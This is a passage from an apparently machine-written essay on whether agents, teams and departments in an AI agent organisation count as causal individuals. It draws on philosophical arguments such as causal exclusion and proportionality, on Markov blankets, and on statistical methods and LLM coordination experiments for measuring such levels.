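Between the last two rows, the highest-scoring level changes from departments to teams. The switch happens when tasks stay in the team about 91.06 per cent of the time, so at 91 per cent a difference of six hand-offs in ten thousand would reverse the result.

Keeping several levels doesn't fully avoid this problem. In the second row, departments have a gain of 0.001 over teams, so they belong to the emergent hierarchy. In the third row their gain would be −0.010, so they drop out. Requiring a positive gain creates a sharp cutoff, as the exclusion postulate does. But the newer theory also gives us the size of the gain, and a gain of 0.001 makes it clear that a small change could remove departments from the hierarchy.

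The near-tie also exists only for effectiveness. Teams have an EI of 1.424 bits in the second row and 1.447 bits in the third, about twice the 0.714 bits for departments.

### Reporting a profile

Because the results depend so much on the measure and the comparison, a useful report gives the score for every level examined, not just the highest-scoring one. It should also state how the researcher weighted the states, how long the time step was, and which groupings were left out. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* argues more abstractly that a level is best only for a chosen property and a chosen set of permitted groupings, and even then there may be more than one best level. If several properties matter, there may be no overall ranking. In one of the paper's examples, simplifying a polygon from 81 corners to 9 improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another.

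If a system has several peaks, the report should list them all, along with the lowest scores between them. It should define which systems count as neighbours, because a broader definition leaves fewer peaks. If the system changes over time, the report should also include how long each peak lasts. The yeast model has thirty-three peaks, but only five last through every state, so reporting only the total would be misleading. The report should separately identify any peak that scores lower than a finer level, since some rules would accept it and others wouldn't.

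On a plateau, where neighbouring levels score the same, the choice between them depends on how much the coarser levels leave out. In Hoel's example with four identical states, effectiveness stays at 1 as the description shrinks from five states to two, but EI falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit, so his rule of choosing the most detailed of the tied levels makes sense. The rule makes less sense for the original organisation, where the agent and team levels tie on EI. The team description is shorter and loses nothing that helps to predict which team will have the task next, so a manager could reasonably prefer it.

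Analysts should report levels as tied when their scores differ by less than the likely error. In real logs, that error depends partly on the number of hand-offs recorded. If the hand-off rates in the second row of the near-tie could be wrong by half a percentage point, the data are compatible with either level winning, and picking one would overstate the precision of the data. If a decision depends on the answer, analysts can collect more data, or choose a level for a practical reason and say so. They should decide how small a difference counts as a tie before calculating the scores, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a threshold that produces the winner they prefer.

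Even when one level clearly scores highest, the result needs to be reported with its margin over a named alternative. In the original organisation, departments have the highest effectiveness of the three levels on the chart, 0.157 above the best grouping beneath them. Small errors in the hand-off rates would not erase that margin, but ranking the levels by EI would put departments last of the three. The choice of measure also matters for the two rings, which were designed to have a single emergent level. Merging each ring into one state gives an effectiveness of 1 but an EI of 1 bit, compared with 2.28 bits for the eight separate states. By the 2013 test, this system has no causal emergence.

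## Accepting individuals at every level

Several levels of an organisation can score well even if not all of them cause anything. If a team's members already account for everything that happens, it is unclear what the team itself causes. This doubt is the basis of the causal exclusion argument against every level except the lowest. Pluralists have to answer that argument before they can accept individuals at several levels, let alone at all of them.

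### The causal exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim wanted to know how a mind can move a body if the brain already does so. The same reasoning applies to teams. Suppose agent A1 has the task and it then goes to team B. Did this happen because A1 had the task, or because team A had it? Adapted to this case, the argument has four premises:

1. Team A has the task only because one of its members has it.
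2. The members' states are enough to account for whatever happens next.
3. Team A's having the task is not the same fact as A1's having it, because A2 could have had it instead.
4. Effects do not regularly have two separate causes that are each sufficient, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at once.

If A1's state is enough to cause the effect, and the team's state is a different state, then the team's state is either a redundant second cause or not a cause at all. The last premise rules out regular redundancy, so the team seems to cause nothing.

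Kim's own version concerns physical causes. As *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* quotes him, a physical event that has a cause at a given time "has a sufficient physical cause" at that time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, a cause may be sufficient if it fixes its effect's probability, even if it doesn't make the effect certain. When A1 has the task, the probability that team B has it next is 0.15, and adding that team A has the task doesn't change that probability.

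The argument applies to any property that different physical arrangements can produce. AI agents have such properties too, since the same model can run on different chips. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss teams must also dismiss agents and everything else above fundamental physics. Some philosophers find this reassuring, because hardly anyone doubts that infections and earthquakes cause things. Kim replied that the puzzle is how they can cause things, not whether they do.

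Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation. The difficulty is clear if a cause must make a difference to its effect. A1 having the task may be sufficient for what followed, but if the same thing would have followed with A2 having it, then it made no difference that A1 in particular had it.

### Wholes do not compete with their parts

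When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both he and his foot hurt her. One being a cause doesn't rule out the other, and unlike two assassins who fatally shoot the same person, Gus and his foot don't act independently. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker developed a similar idea about properties. On his view, the causal powers of a higher-level property are some of the powers of the lower-level property that produces it. A1's having the task makes it 80 per cent likely that team A will have it next, and the team's having the task makes this equally likely, through A1.

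This seems a good answer to the exclusion argument. It supports the claim that teams and agents can both be causes, but not that teams add causal power beyond that of their parts. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede even more, holding that only the lower-level property produces the effect, while the higher-level one is relevant to explaining it.

A bag of apples doesn't compete with the apples in it. If the same is true of other wholes and their parts, the double-counting argument for IIT's ban on overlapping complexes also fails. Two pairs that share only A2 are less like Gus and his foot, since neither pair contains the other, but we still need to count A2's contribution only once.

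The reply defeats the ban as a general rule about individuals, but not as a rule about conscious subjects, because Gus and his foot can both hurt Lilian without both being conscious. It therefore doesn't answer IIT's argument from the definiteness of experience.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo defended higher-level causes in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that when Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, it is misleading to say she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo concludes that the redness is the better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what mattered and nothing more.

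We can apply the same test to the eight agents by comparing how likely an effect is under different descriptions of who has the task now.

| What happens next | A1 has it now | Team A has it now | Department of teams A and B has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A has the task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| That department has the task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

"A1 had it" is too specific to explain why team A has the task next, because A2 having it would have had the same effect. "The department had it" is too broad, because the probability that team A has the task next is 0.80 if team A had it but only 0.15 if team B did. The team is therefore the proportional cause. If we want to explain why the task stays in the department, naming the team is too specific.

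Proportionality supports two of the higher levels but counts against the lowest one. Because teammates have identical rows in the table, no single agent is the proportional cause of anything that happens at the next step. A pluralist who wants agents, teams and departments all to be causes can't rely on this reply alone.

If agents are instead more likely to keep the task than to hand it to their teammate, which member of a team has the task affects which agent has it next, but not which team does. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, discusses this kind of conditional irrelevance alongside proportionality and stability (whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change). *Autonomy generalised* builds on his account and allows a higher level's independence to be partial, with some details mattering and others not. For the eight agents, conditional irrelevance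 is the same condition that makes teams and departments closed levels in the work of Rosas and colleagues, so a researcher can check it from the transition table.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that proportionality can favour descriptions so general that they are almost empty. An example is "Sophie pecked because something that makes her peck was present", which includes everything relevant and nothing else, but explains very little. Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality to avoid earlier problems of this sort. Any formula that avoids them probably has to restrict which descriptions we may compare, since we can always invent a variable that fits one effect perfectly.

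Proportionality doesn't refute IIT's ban on overlap, because it is also a rule for choosing one level over others, even though the chosen level can differ between effects. A defender of IIT could accept proportionality and add that only one level is chosen for a system's effect on itself.

### Different levels answer different questions

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, compare two disagreements about a bushfire. If one person blames lightning and another blames a discarded match, they are probably not both right. But lightning and climate change can both be correct explanations, because the first explains the fire at the level of weather and the second at the level of climate.

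Philosophers have developed this idea in several ways. Christian List treats levels as more or less detailed descriptions of a system, where the detailed description determines the coarser one but not the reverse. Carl Craver looks for levels at which one can explain what a biological system does by how its parts work together, each with its own function. The relevant parts might be teams if the question is about a missed deadline, or the agents that wrote and reviewed the code if it is about a faulty line.

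This reply answers Kim if the agent and the team explain different things. For example, when someone hails a cab, the detailed state of their brain explains exactly how their arm moves, while their belief that a cab is coming explains why they hail it. The reply is less persuasive when the two levels are supposed to explain exactly the same event.

It also doesn't count against IIT's ban, because under IIT scientists can already study levels that are not complexes, and a useful explanation in terms of teams doesn't show that the team exists for itself.

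### Blankets within blankets

Even if several levels can be causes, pluralists still have to say what the individuals at those levels are. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of boundary variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

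Suppose a client is equally likely to be busy or idle. A coordinator matches the client's state 90 per cent of the time, and an agent who hears only from the coordinator matches the coordinator's state 90 per cent of the time. The agent then matches the client 82 per cent of the time, so its state carries 0.32 bits of information about the client. The coordinator is the blanket between them because, once we know its state, the agent's state gives no further information about the client.

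Friston divides blankets into sensory states, which the inside doesn't influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't influence. A cell's receptors and the movements of its surface are rough examples. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, then builds larger things from smaller ones:

1. Describe a system by equations in which each state changes partly in a regular way and partly at random.
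2. Divide the states into things, each with an inside and a blanket.
3. Drop the insides and combine the blanket states into averages that change more slowly.
4. Treat those averages as the states of the next level, where they follow equations of the same form, and repeat.

Friston illustrates the levels by zooming in on a solar system. From far away, only the average properties of each planet's surface matter. Closer up, the Earth's weather and geography become visible, then the commuters in a city, then the brain of a single commuter, then the cells in that brain. At each step, what was hidden inside a blanket becomes a set of smaller things with blankets of their own.

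Friston concludes that there is "no privileged scale", except the scale that matters for the thing in question. People often quote the first part without the exception. He thinks internal states matter where one can interpret them as carrying beliefs about the outside, which happens only at certain scales. Those scales must be large enough to average out random fluctuations, but the things at them must still behave autonomously. His view is therefore permissive about what counts as a thing but more selective about which things are autonomous.

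*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2020) extends nested blankets from cells to societies. They are easier to accept for cells than for societies. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) point out in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* that the statistical boundaries of people in groups are often temporary, spread out and multiple. For example, someone can belong to a family, a company and a choir, and leave any of them.

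Kaufmann and colleagues also object that earlier simulations built the group in from the start, for example by giving each member an innate role. In their own model, two simple agents search a ring of 60 cells for food. Each has its own target, and they share a third. The researchers varied whether the agents could infer each other's beliefs and whether they aligned their goals, and found that these abilities improved the pair's performance. This is evidence that better coordination can arise from the agents themselves, but weaker evidence that the pair is an individual, since two strangers carrying a sofa also do better when they understand each other.

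### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Markov blankets were originally a tool for deciding which variables an analyst can ignore. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket used this way a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They distinguish it from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to correspond to a real boundary such as a cell's membrane, and they object to inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket.

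An AI organisation illustrates the risk. An analyst who records only whether agents are busy or idle might find that two coordinators form a blanket around a team. But if everyone in the company reads and writes notes in the same database, the content of those notes constantly crosses the supposed boundary. The analyst's model contains a blanket because it leaves out that content.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but replace Bruineberg and colleagues' sharp divide with a continuum. A researcher can begin with a blanket as a modelling tool and then add claims about how the boundary works, such as that a cell continually rebuilds its own membrane. The more specific those claims are, the closer the model comes to describing something in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues worry that the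 added claims then provide the whole explanation, but Seth and colleagues reply that the blanket still specifies which parts of the model concern the boundary.

This is a reasonable defence of using blankets in science, but it doesn't support the view that every statistical blanket encloses an individual. Under this defence, a blanket needs further evidence before it supports a claim about a real boundary.

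Blankets alone also can't identify individuals, because they are too common. In a chain of five agents where each hears only from the one before, any of the middle three separates the agents before it from those after it. The formula also doesn't determine which side is the individual, because swapping "inside" and "outside" leaves it unchanged. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports Baltieri and Suzuki's finding that neither the free energy principle (Friston's wider theory) nor IIT meets all three proposed conditions for agency: individuality, an asymmetry between the agent and its surroundings, and norms by which the agent can do well or badly.

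### Cells, tissues and organisms

Biologists have reasons for pluralism that don't depend on Markov blankets. Experiments on heart cells support Denis Noble's principle that no level of causality is privileged. Holding a cell's voltage constant breaks the loop between the voltage and the channels that produce it. The channels then stop opening and closing in rhythm, even though the experimenter hasn't altered them. This is good evidence that a property of the whole cell affects its parts.

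The principle gives biologists a reason not to assume that genes are the real causes and everything else is a consequence. But it doesn't imply that every level is equally important in every case, or that every level contains individuals.

The biologist Michael Levin describes bodies as nested layers of competent parts, in which cells, tissues and organs each solve problems. In experiments by his group, tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places still grew into largely normal frogs, because the organs took unusual routes to roughly the right positions. Levin thinks researchers should determine by experiment how much agency to attribute to a part, using whichever description lets them predict and control it most efficiently. A tissue counts as an agent if treating it as having a goal works better than tracking its molecules. Many groupings of cells could fail this test, so Levin's pluralism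 is much less permissive than the phrase "agency at every level" suggests.

Other pluralists use more than one criterion. Philosophers of biology such as Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguish evolutionary individuals, which reproduce and can undergo natural selection, from organisms, whose parts work together to maintain the whole. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses glowing bacteria that help hide its silhouette from predators below. Squid and bacteria work together like parts of one organism, but each young squid collects its bacteria from the sea, so the combination doesn't reproduce as a unit. The combination can be one organism and many evolutionary individuals. These two counts don't contradict each other as long as everyone names the criterion they are using, and each criterion can still be strict.

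*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes especially demanding criteria for agency in collectives. A group would have to regenerate the constraints that keep it going, have its own standard of viability, and measure and control things in ways that its members' agency doesn't fully explain. Complicated behaviour isn't enough, so a team of AI agents that can plan and remember would probably still fail if people had to restart it, repair it and decide what counts as success. The paper presents its measures as a guide to what researchers would need to find out, not as validated tests.

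### Agents made of agents

Some AI alignment researchers want one theory of agency that covers parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls the lack of good mathematics for agents composed of other agents a critical gap in AI safety. A suitable theory would have to represent agents at every level by the same type of object, be expressive enough for real situations such as conflicts between levels, and represent something like goals and beliefs. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first requirement because a contract isn't an agent.

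For now, Kulveit uses an informal test based on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A group counts as a higher-level agent if such predictions work well for the group as a whole. A corporation will often pass, while a crowd in a shopping centre probably won't.

Under Kulveit's post, one commenter points out that a hierarchical theory need not be scale-free. A theory with three layers that do different things is hierarchical, but a scale-free theory must apply the same principles at every scale. Another commenter suggests that a group has collective intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its joint choice the single best one. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a coin. Each may have a good reason to toss if it thinks the other would exploit a predictable choice.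 But tossing two coins produces an average of the four possible outcomes, which can't be better than all of them. By this test, the pair can therefore lack collective intent even though each agent has intent of its own.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) take a formal step towards a scale-free theory. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours. To form a composite agent, they raise each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products to add up to 1 across outcomes. The composite is also a probability distribution over outcomes, so it can be a member of a larger composite.

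A member benefits if its average log-probability is higher under the composite's distribution P than under its own distribution Pᵢ:

Σ P(o) log₂ Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log₂ Pᵢ(o)

The sums run over the outcomes o. In this invented example, two agents with equal weights consider three plans.

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan both favour | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9375 |
| Agent 1's second choice | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03125 |
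| Agent 2's second choice | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03125 |

Each agent's score rises from −0.516 to −0.459, so both benefit. The composite puts less weight on the plans they disagree about and more on the one they share.

Lee and colleagues proved that this can't happen when there are only two outcomes. The composite's probabilities lie between those of its members, so if two agents favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly is worse off, and if they favour different outcomes, both are worse off. They also proved that averaging the members' probabilities can never make some members better off without making others worse off. In the example, averaging lowers both scores to −0.643.

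These results show that a scale-free description can lead to different verdicts at different scales. Only some groups can form a composite that benefits every member. Lee and colleagues also expect that a member can benefit while one of its parts loses out. But mutual benefit isn't evidence that a group has formed. The two agents in the table would pass the test even if they had never exchanged a message, because it uses only their preferences.

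*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a test based on behaviour instead. It treats a group as one agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational agent in place of several parts, makes the same predictions as the detailed model, including predictions about interventions. In one example, a learning system has a critic, which tries to predict rewards accurately, and an actor, which chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims for reward, but the paper proves that one can correctly model the two together as a single agent that aims for reward.

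They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. They compared their prediction errors with those from a baseline that ignored the changes.

| How each country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| A voting rule designed to encourage honest votes (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) | 95.0% lower |
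| The median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 9.3% higher |

Lee and colleagues compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random, so averaging is a poor way to form a collective agent according to two quite different approaches. The simulation is only an illustration, and its high error may partly reflect the difficulty of learning to translate citizens' preferences into a country's. Still, it shows how the same people can be more or less like one agent depending on how they make decisions.

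### When individuals are too cheap

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as a rational agent if we say it is indifferent to every outcome, since all its actions are then equally good. To rule this out, they require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose policies never respond to anything can't together form such an agent.

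Levels can be just as easy to produce. Robertson and Wilson note that dropping a decimal place from every measurement produces a new level of description but teaches us nothing. Most ways of grouping the eight agents put together agents that have nothing relevant in common. If every grouping contains individuals, then A1 and C1 together are as much an individual as team A is.

A permissive pluralist can accept this and reply that all such groupings exist, though few are important. On this view, the pair of A1 and C1 exists but is useless for prediction or control. The position is consistent and avoids drawing an arbitrary line between what exists and what doesn't. But it makes the answer to "is this team an individual?" always yes. To learn what they wanted to know, people would have to ask how important the team is, and answering that requires the scores and tests that permissive pluralism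 seemed to make unnecessary.

Earned pluralism applies a test from the start. In the 1970s, the philosopher William Wimsatt suggested that levels of organisation are peaks of regularity and predictability among the many possible ways of organising matter. Another test, from Jansma and Hoel, requires a positive gain. In the table below, a peak is a grouping that scores higher than any grouping reached by merging two groups, splitting one group or moving one agent.

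| Test applied to the eight agents | Agents | Teams | Departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in EI | pass | pass | fail |
| Peak in effectiveness | fail | fail | pass |
| Positive gain in effectiveness | pass | pass | pass |
| Gain in effectiveness of at least 0.10 | pass | fail | pass |

All four tests use the same transition table. Wimsatt's idea gives opposite results depending on how one measures regularity. Requiring only a positive gain admits all three levels, but raising the threshold to 0.10 excludes the teams.

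Tying levels to a purpose can settle some of these choices. If a dispatcher needs to know which team will have a task next, teams are the right level, and anyone with the same question should reach the same answer. But the purpose needs some restriction, because someone could ask whether the next holder will be the first or second member of its team, and no grouping helps predict that. It therefore seems best to require both a question that someone has reason to ask and evidence that the proposed level helps answer it.

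Earned pluralism thus still faces part of the selection problem, because it needs a measure and a threshold. The voting results raise the same difficulty, since they do not show whether an 88.6 per cent reduction in error makes a country an agent or only something like one.

The positive-gain test has only part of this problem. Under IIT, a researcher can't be sure that a team is a complex without checking every larger system that contains it. Scoring the teams and every finer grouping beneath them is enough to settle whether the teams pass the positive-gain test, and a high score for departments can't disqualify them later.

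## Measuring the levels of a working AI organisation

The positive-gain test needs a transition table. The eight agents came with one, but a working organisation comes with logs of who held each task, who wrote to whom and which files changed. Getting from logs to scores takes seven steps:

1. Decide what counts as a state and how long a time step lasts.
2. List candidate groupings, some from the organisation chart and some from the data.
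3. Estimate how often each state leads to each of the others.
4. Intervene, for example by reassigning tasks at random, to see whether the estimates reflect causes.
5. Score every grouping.
6. Put an error bar on each score, and compare it with the score of agents that never interacted.
7. Repeat the analysis with a different measure.

### States and time steps

The task holder is the easiest thing to record, and it keeps the table small, with 64 entries for eight agents. But two agents who discussed a task all day without handing it over would appear to have no contact. Recording messages would reveal the contact, and recording plans or actions such as file edits might show whether it made any difference, but the table would be much larger. Even recording only whether each of the eight agents is busy or idle gives 256 states and 65,536 entries, so analysts will usually have to sort messages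 and plans into a few broad types.

A message can be internal at one level and external at another. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which a group of agents has its own Markov blanket. When these conditions hold, channels between members are internal to the group, and only channels to the outside world remain in its blanket. A message from A1 to B1 therefore crosses team A's boundary but not the department's.

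The choice of time step can hide a level. From one hand-off to the next, teams have 1.066 bits of EI and departments have 0.714. If an analyst looks only at every tenth hand-off, both have about 0.09 bits, and teams are ahead by just 0.0002, because after ten hand-offs a task that is still in the department is almost equally likely to be with either team. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, stress that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the outcome or the time step, and recommend trying at least one alternative for each.

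### Groupings from the chart and from the data

The organisation chart supplies the first candidates. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, describe how to find others in the data. They measure the mutual information between the internal states of every pair of agents, split the agents where the links are weakest, and then split each part the same way. They suggest stopping when links within the parts are hardly stronger than links between them, or when the split changes from one sample to the next.

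We can try this on the eight agents, using hand-off rates as the links. The first round of splitting separates the departments. An agent passes the task to any given colleague in its department with an average probability of 0.183, compared with 0.0125 for an agent in the other department. The second round separates the teams within each department. The probability is 0.40 for a teammate and 0.075 for each agent in the department's other team. A third round would leave only single agents. The method works well here partly because each group divides into two. If a department had three equal teams, its first split would have to keep two of them together, which would add a level that doesn't exist.

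A chart may also list teams that the data don't support. Eight agents can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways, and the pairs on our chart have the highest effectiveness. If a real chart's pairs ranked fiftieth, the agents probably wouldn't be working in those teams. Groupings found in the data need a different check, because they were selected for fitting that data well. The analyst can find them in one half of the log and score them on the other.

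### How many hand-offs are enough

Suppose that a team hands tasks to its sister team 4 per cent of the time, as in the near-tie between teams and departments. Estimating a rate p to within a margin d at 95 per cent confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent observations. For a 4 per cent rate and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 5,900 hand-offs. They must all start from the same team, so four teams need about 23,600. Narrowing the margin to 0.06 of a point, which is what it would take to settle the near-tie, raises the figure for one rate to about 410,000.

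Real hand-offs are seldom independent, because those within a project tend to be similar. If every project has ten hand-offs with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of hand-offs needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 5,900 to about 11,200. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole projects. The analyst randomly draws as many projects as the original log contains, allowing repeats, then recalculates every score, and repeats the process many times. The most useful result is the spread in the difference between two levels' scores, since errors in the log affect both.

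Short logs also bias the comparison towards fine descriptions. In the original organisation, agents and teams have equal EI because teammates have identical rows. In a log of 1,000 hand-offs, with 125 from each agent, teammates' rows will differ slightly by chance, and the calculation treats those differences as information. On average, this adds about 0.04 bits to the agents' score and less than 0.01 bits to the teams'. Agents would score higher in practically every log of this size. The analyst can simulate logs in which teammates are identical and score those too, to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

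### Reassigning tasks, replacing members and cutting channels

Jansma and Hoel warn that transition tables inferred from observation usually don't capture cause and effect. Suppose a dispatcher gives team A every task that needs a security check, and only team B can do the checks. The log will show a strong link from A to B. If the dispatcher starts assigning tasks at random, much of that link will move to the other teams, because it depended on the tasks, not on team A.

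Random assignment is the most direct intervention, since it sets the state of the system as EI requires. Replacing a member instead tests whether a pattern depends on that particular member. If a fresh copy with no memory replaces A2 and the team's pattern of hand-offs continues, the pattern probably comes from the role and not from anything A2 had learned.

Cutting the channel between two groups shows whether they depend on each other. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) is a clean model for this test because its agents are identical and send no messages, and the experimenter varies only whose past actions each agent can see. In a real organisation, blocking messages may be too crude, because agents may react to the silence. Substituting messages from an unrelated run would be closer to IIT's method of replacing a connection with noise.

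Experimenters can test an organisation that they can't rerun by introducing something into it and observing the response. In *Superminds Test* (2026), a probing agent posts problems on MoltBook, a live platform for AI agents, to see whether the replies combine information from several contributors. Simulations allow more control because experimenters can replay the same moment with a single change. *CAMO* (2026) uses such replays to trace a group's outcome back through its structure to the behaviour of its members.

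Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found that a team's behaviour can't always be predicted from how strongly pairs of its agents influence each other. Yang changed the opinion a neighbour stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded how far an agent's own opinion moved. DeepSeek's model moved 0.43 points for each point of change and Claude only 0.15. Yet when six agents discussed an issue in writing, the Claude groups nearly agreed by the end, with an average spread of 3 points, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups kept spreads of 59 to 76.

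Part of that reversal comes from the format. When a single neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, the figure for DeepSeek fell to 0.27 and the figure for GPT-5.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The response to a whole group's written arguments was a better guide to the final spread, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. Influence within a team should therefore be measured in the team, using the kind of messages its members exchange.

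### Copies that look like a team

Ten copies of one model may make the same choices because they had the same training, just as ten clocks show the same time without being connected. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that run on the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters among n agents with correlation ρ is

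n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so ten such agents are worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have been in the training data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes such similarities to shared designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods.

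An analyst can use sham teams to separate this common cause from interaction. The analyst runs the organisation several times on the same tasks, then pairs A1 from one run with A2 from another. These two agents have the same model, instructions and tasks, but have never interacted. Suppose each agent is busy half the time. If real teammates are in the same state 80 per cent of the time, they share 0.278 bits of mutual information. If sham teammates are in the same state 75 per cent of the time, they share 0.189 bits. Only the difference, 0.089 bits, is evidence of interaction.

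Shuffling one agent's record in time is easier but less informative. It removes the effects of interaction, but it also removes the agents' shared response to outside events, such as a deadline that makes everyone busy at once. A higher score in the original data than in the shuffled data could therefore come entirely from the deadline.

Yang's test for opinions needs no sham teams. It starts groups from different average opinions and checks whether the final average depends on the starting one. The final average did depend on it for debatable topics such as remote work. On whether the Earth is flat, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below where they started, while Gemini groups did not move. The agreement in the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups on this question came mostly from the models' existing opinions.

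### Synergy and second measures

Measures of shared information make copies look united. Synergy, the information available only from several agents together, avoids this problem because exact copies repeat the same information. Riedl and Rosas therefore propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

Synergy can give false positives too. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes how a shared environment whose influence changes over time can produce synergy between things that never interact. Synergy is also common. In *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), fewer than one in a thousand randomly generated systems of eight Gaussian variables had more redundancy than synergy. So a positive synergy score is weak evidence of a group unless it exceeds the score of a suitable comparison group.

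Researchers also disagree about how to calculate synergy. Suppose a change goes live only if two reviewers both approve it, and each independently approves half of all changes. Their votes together give 0.811 bits of information about the outcome, and each vote alone gives 0.311. One common method treats the smaller of the two individual amounts as information the votes share, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another, which Riedl and Rosas work through for the same case, measures how much one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote, and gives 0.311 bits. More data can't settle the disagreement, because the two methods define synergy differently.

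Riedl and Rosas advise reporting a second measure that could give a different result from the first, and testing the software on simple cases like this one before using it on real logs. For nested groupings, EI and effectiveness are a suitable pair because they rank the levels of the eight-agent organisation differently.

### Memory, changing roles and the whole organisation

An analyst who uses a table of task holders assumes that only the present holder affects where a task goes next. If B1 usually sends a task back to whoever it came from, the previous holder matters too. The analyst can add the previous holder to the state and check whether predictions improve on a part of the log not used in the estimates. If they do, the original table was incomplete.

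Roles can change too. A team that sends 2 per cent of its tasks to its sister team in one month and 28 per cent in the next averages 15 per cent, which describes neither month. If a table estimated from the first half of the log predicts the second half badly, roles may have changed. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) provides statistical tests for such changes in single agents and in groups, which work even when the analyst can't see inside the agents.

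We can't judge from the scores for agents, teams and departments whether the whole organisation is a good unit. If all eight agents form one state, the task is always in that state, so setting the state rules nothing out. EI is therefore 0, and effectiveness is undefined because the maximum EI is also 0. The same is true of any organisation, however well its members work together.

To score the organisation as a whole, the analyst has to include something outside it. Suppose each task is either in the organisation or with a client, and at each step stays where it is with probability 0.90. The description "inside or outside" then has an EI of 0.531 bits. The analyst can compare this with the EI of finer descriptions, although the result depends partly on how finely the outside is described.

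### Experiments on groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment so far. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so the group needs members that react differently.

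Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and a suggested strategy of halving the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added advice to think about what the others might do. One of the main scores was

I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

where V is the group's present error, V′ is its next error, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than all the separate guesses added together. As with the integration score for nested boundaries, repeated information lowers the result. Ten exact copies could score as low as −9 bits, so a negative score is inconclusive.

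After corrections for small samples and time trends, the typical score was above zero for all three prompts. This evidence depends on pooling the groups, because only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed a test that 5 per cent should pass by chance. A separate test for synergy between pairs of agents was more convincing, as about 32 per cent of groups passed it.

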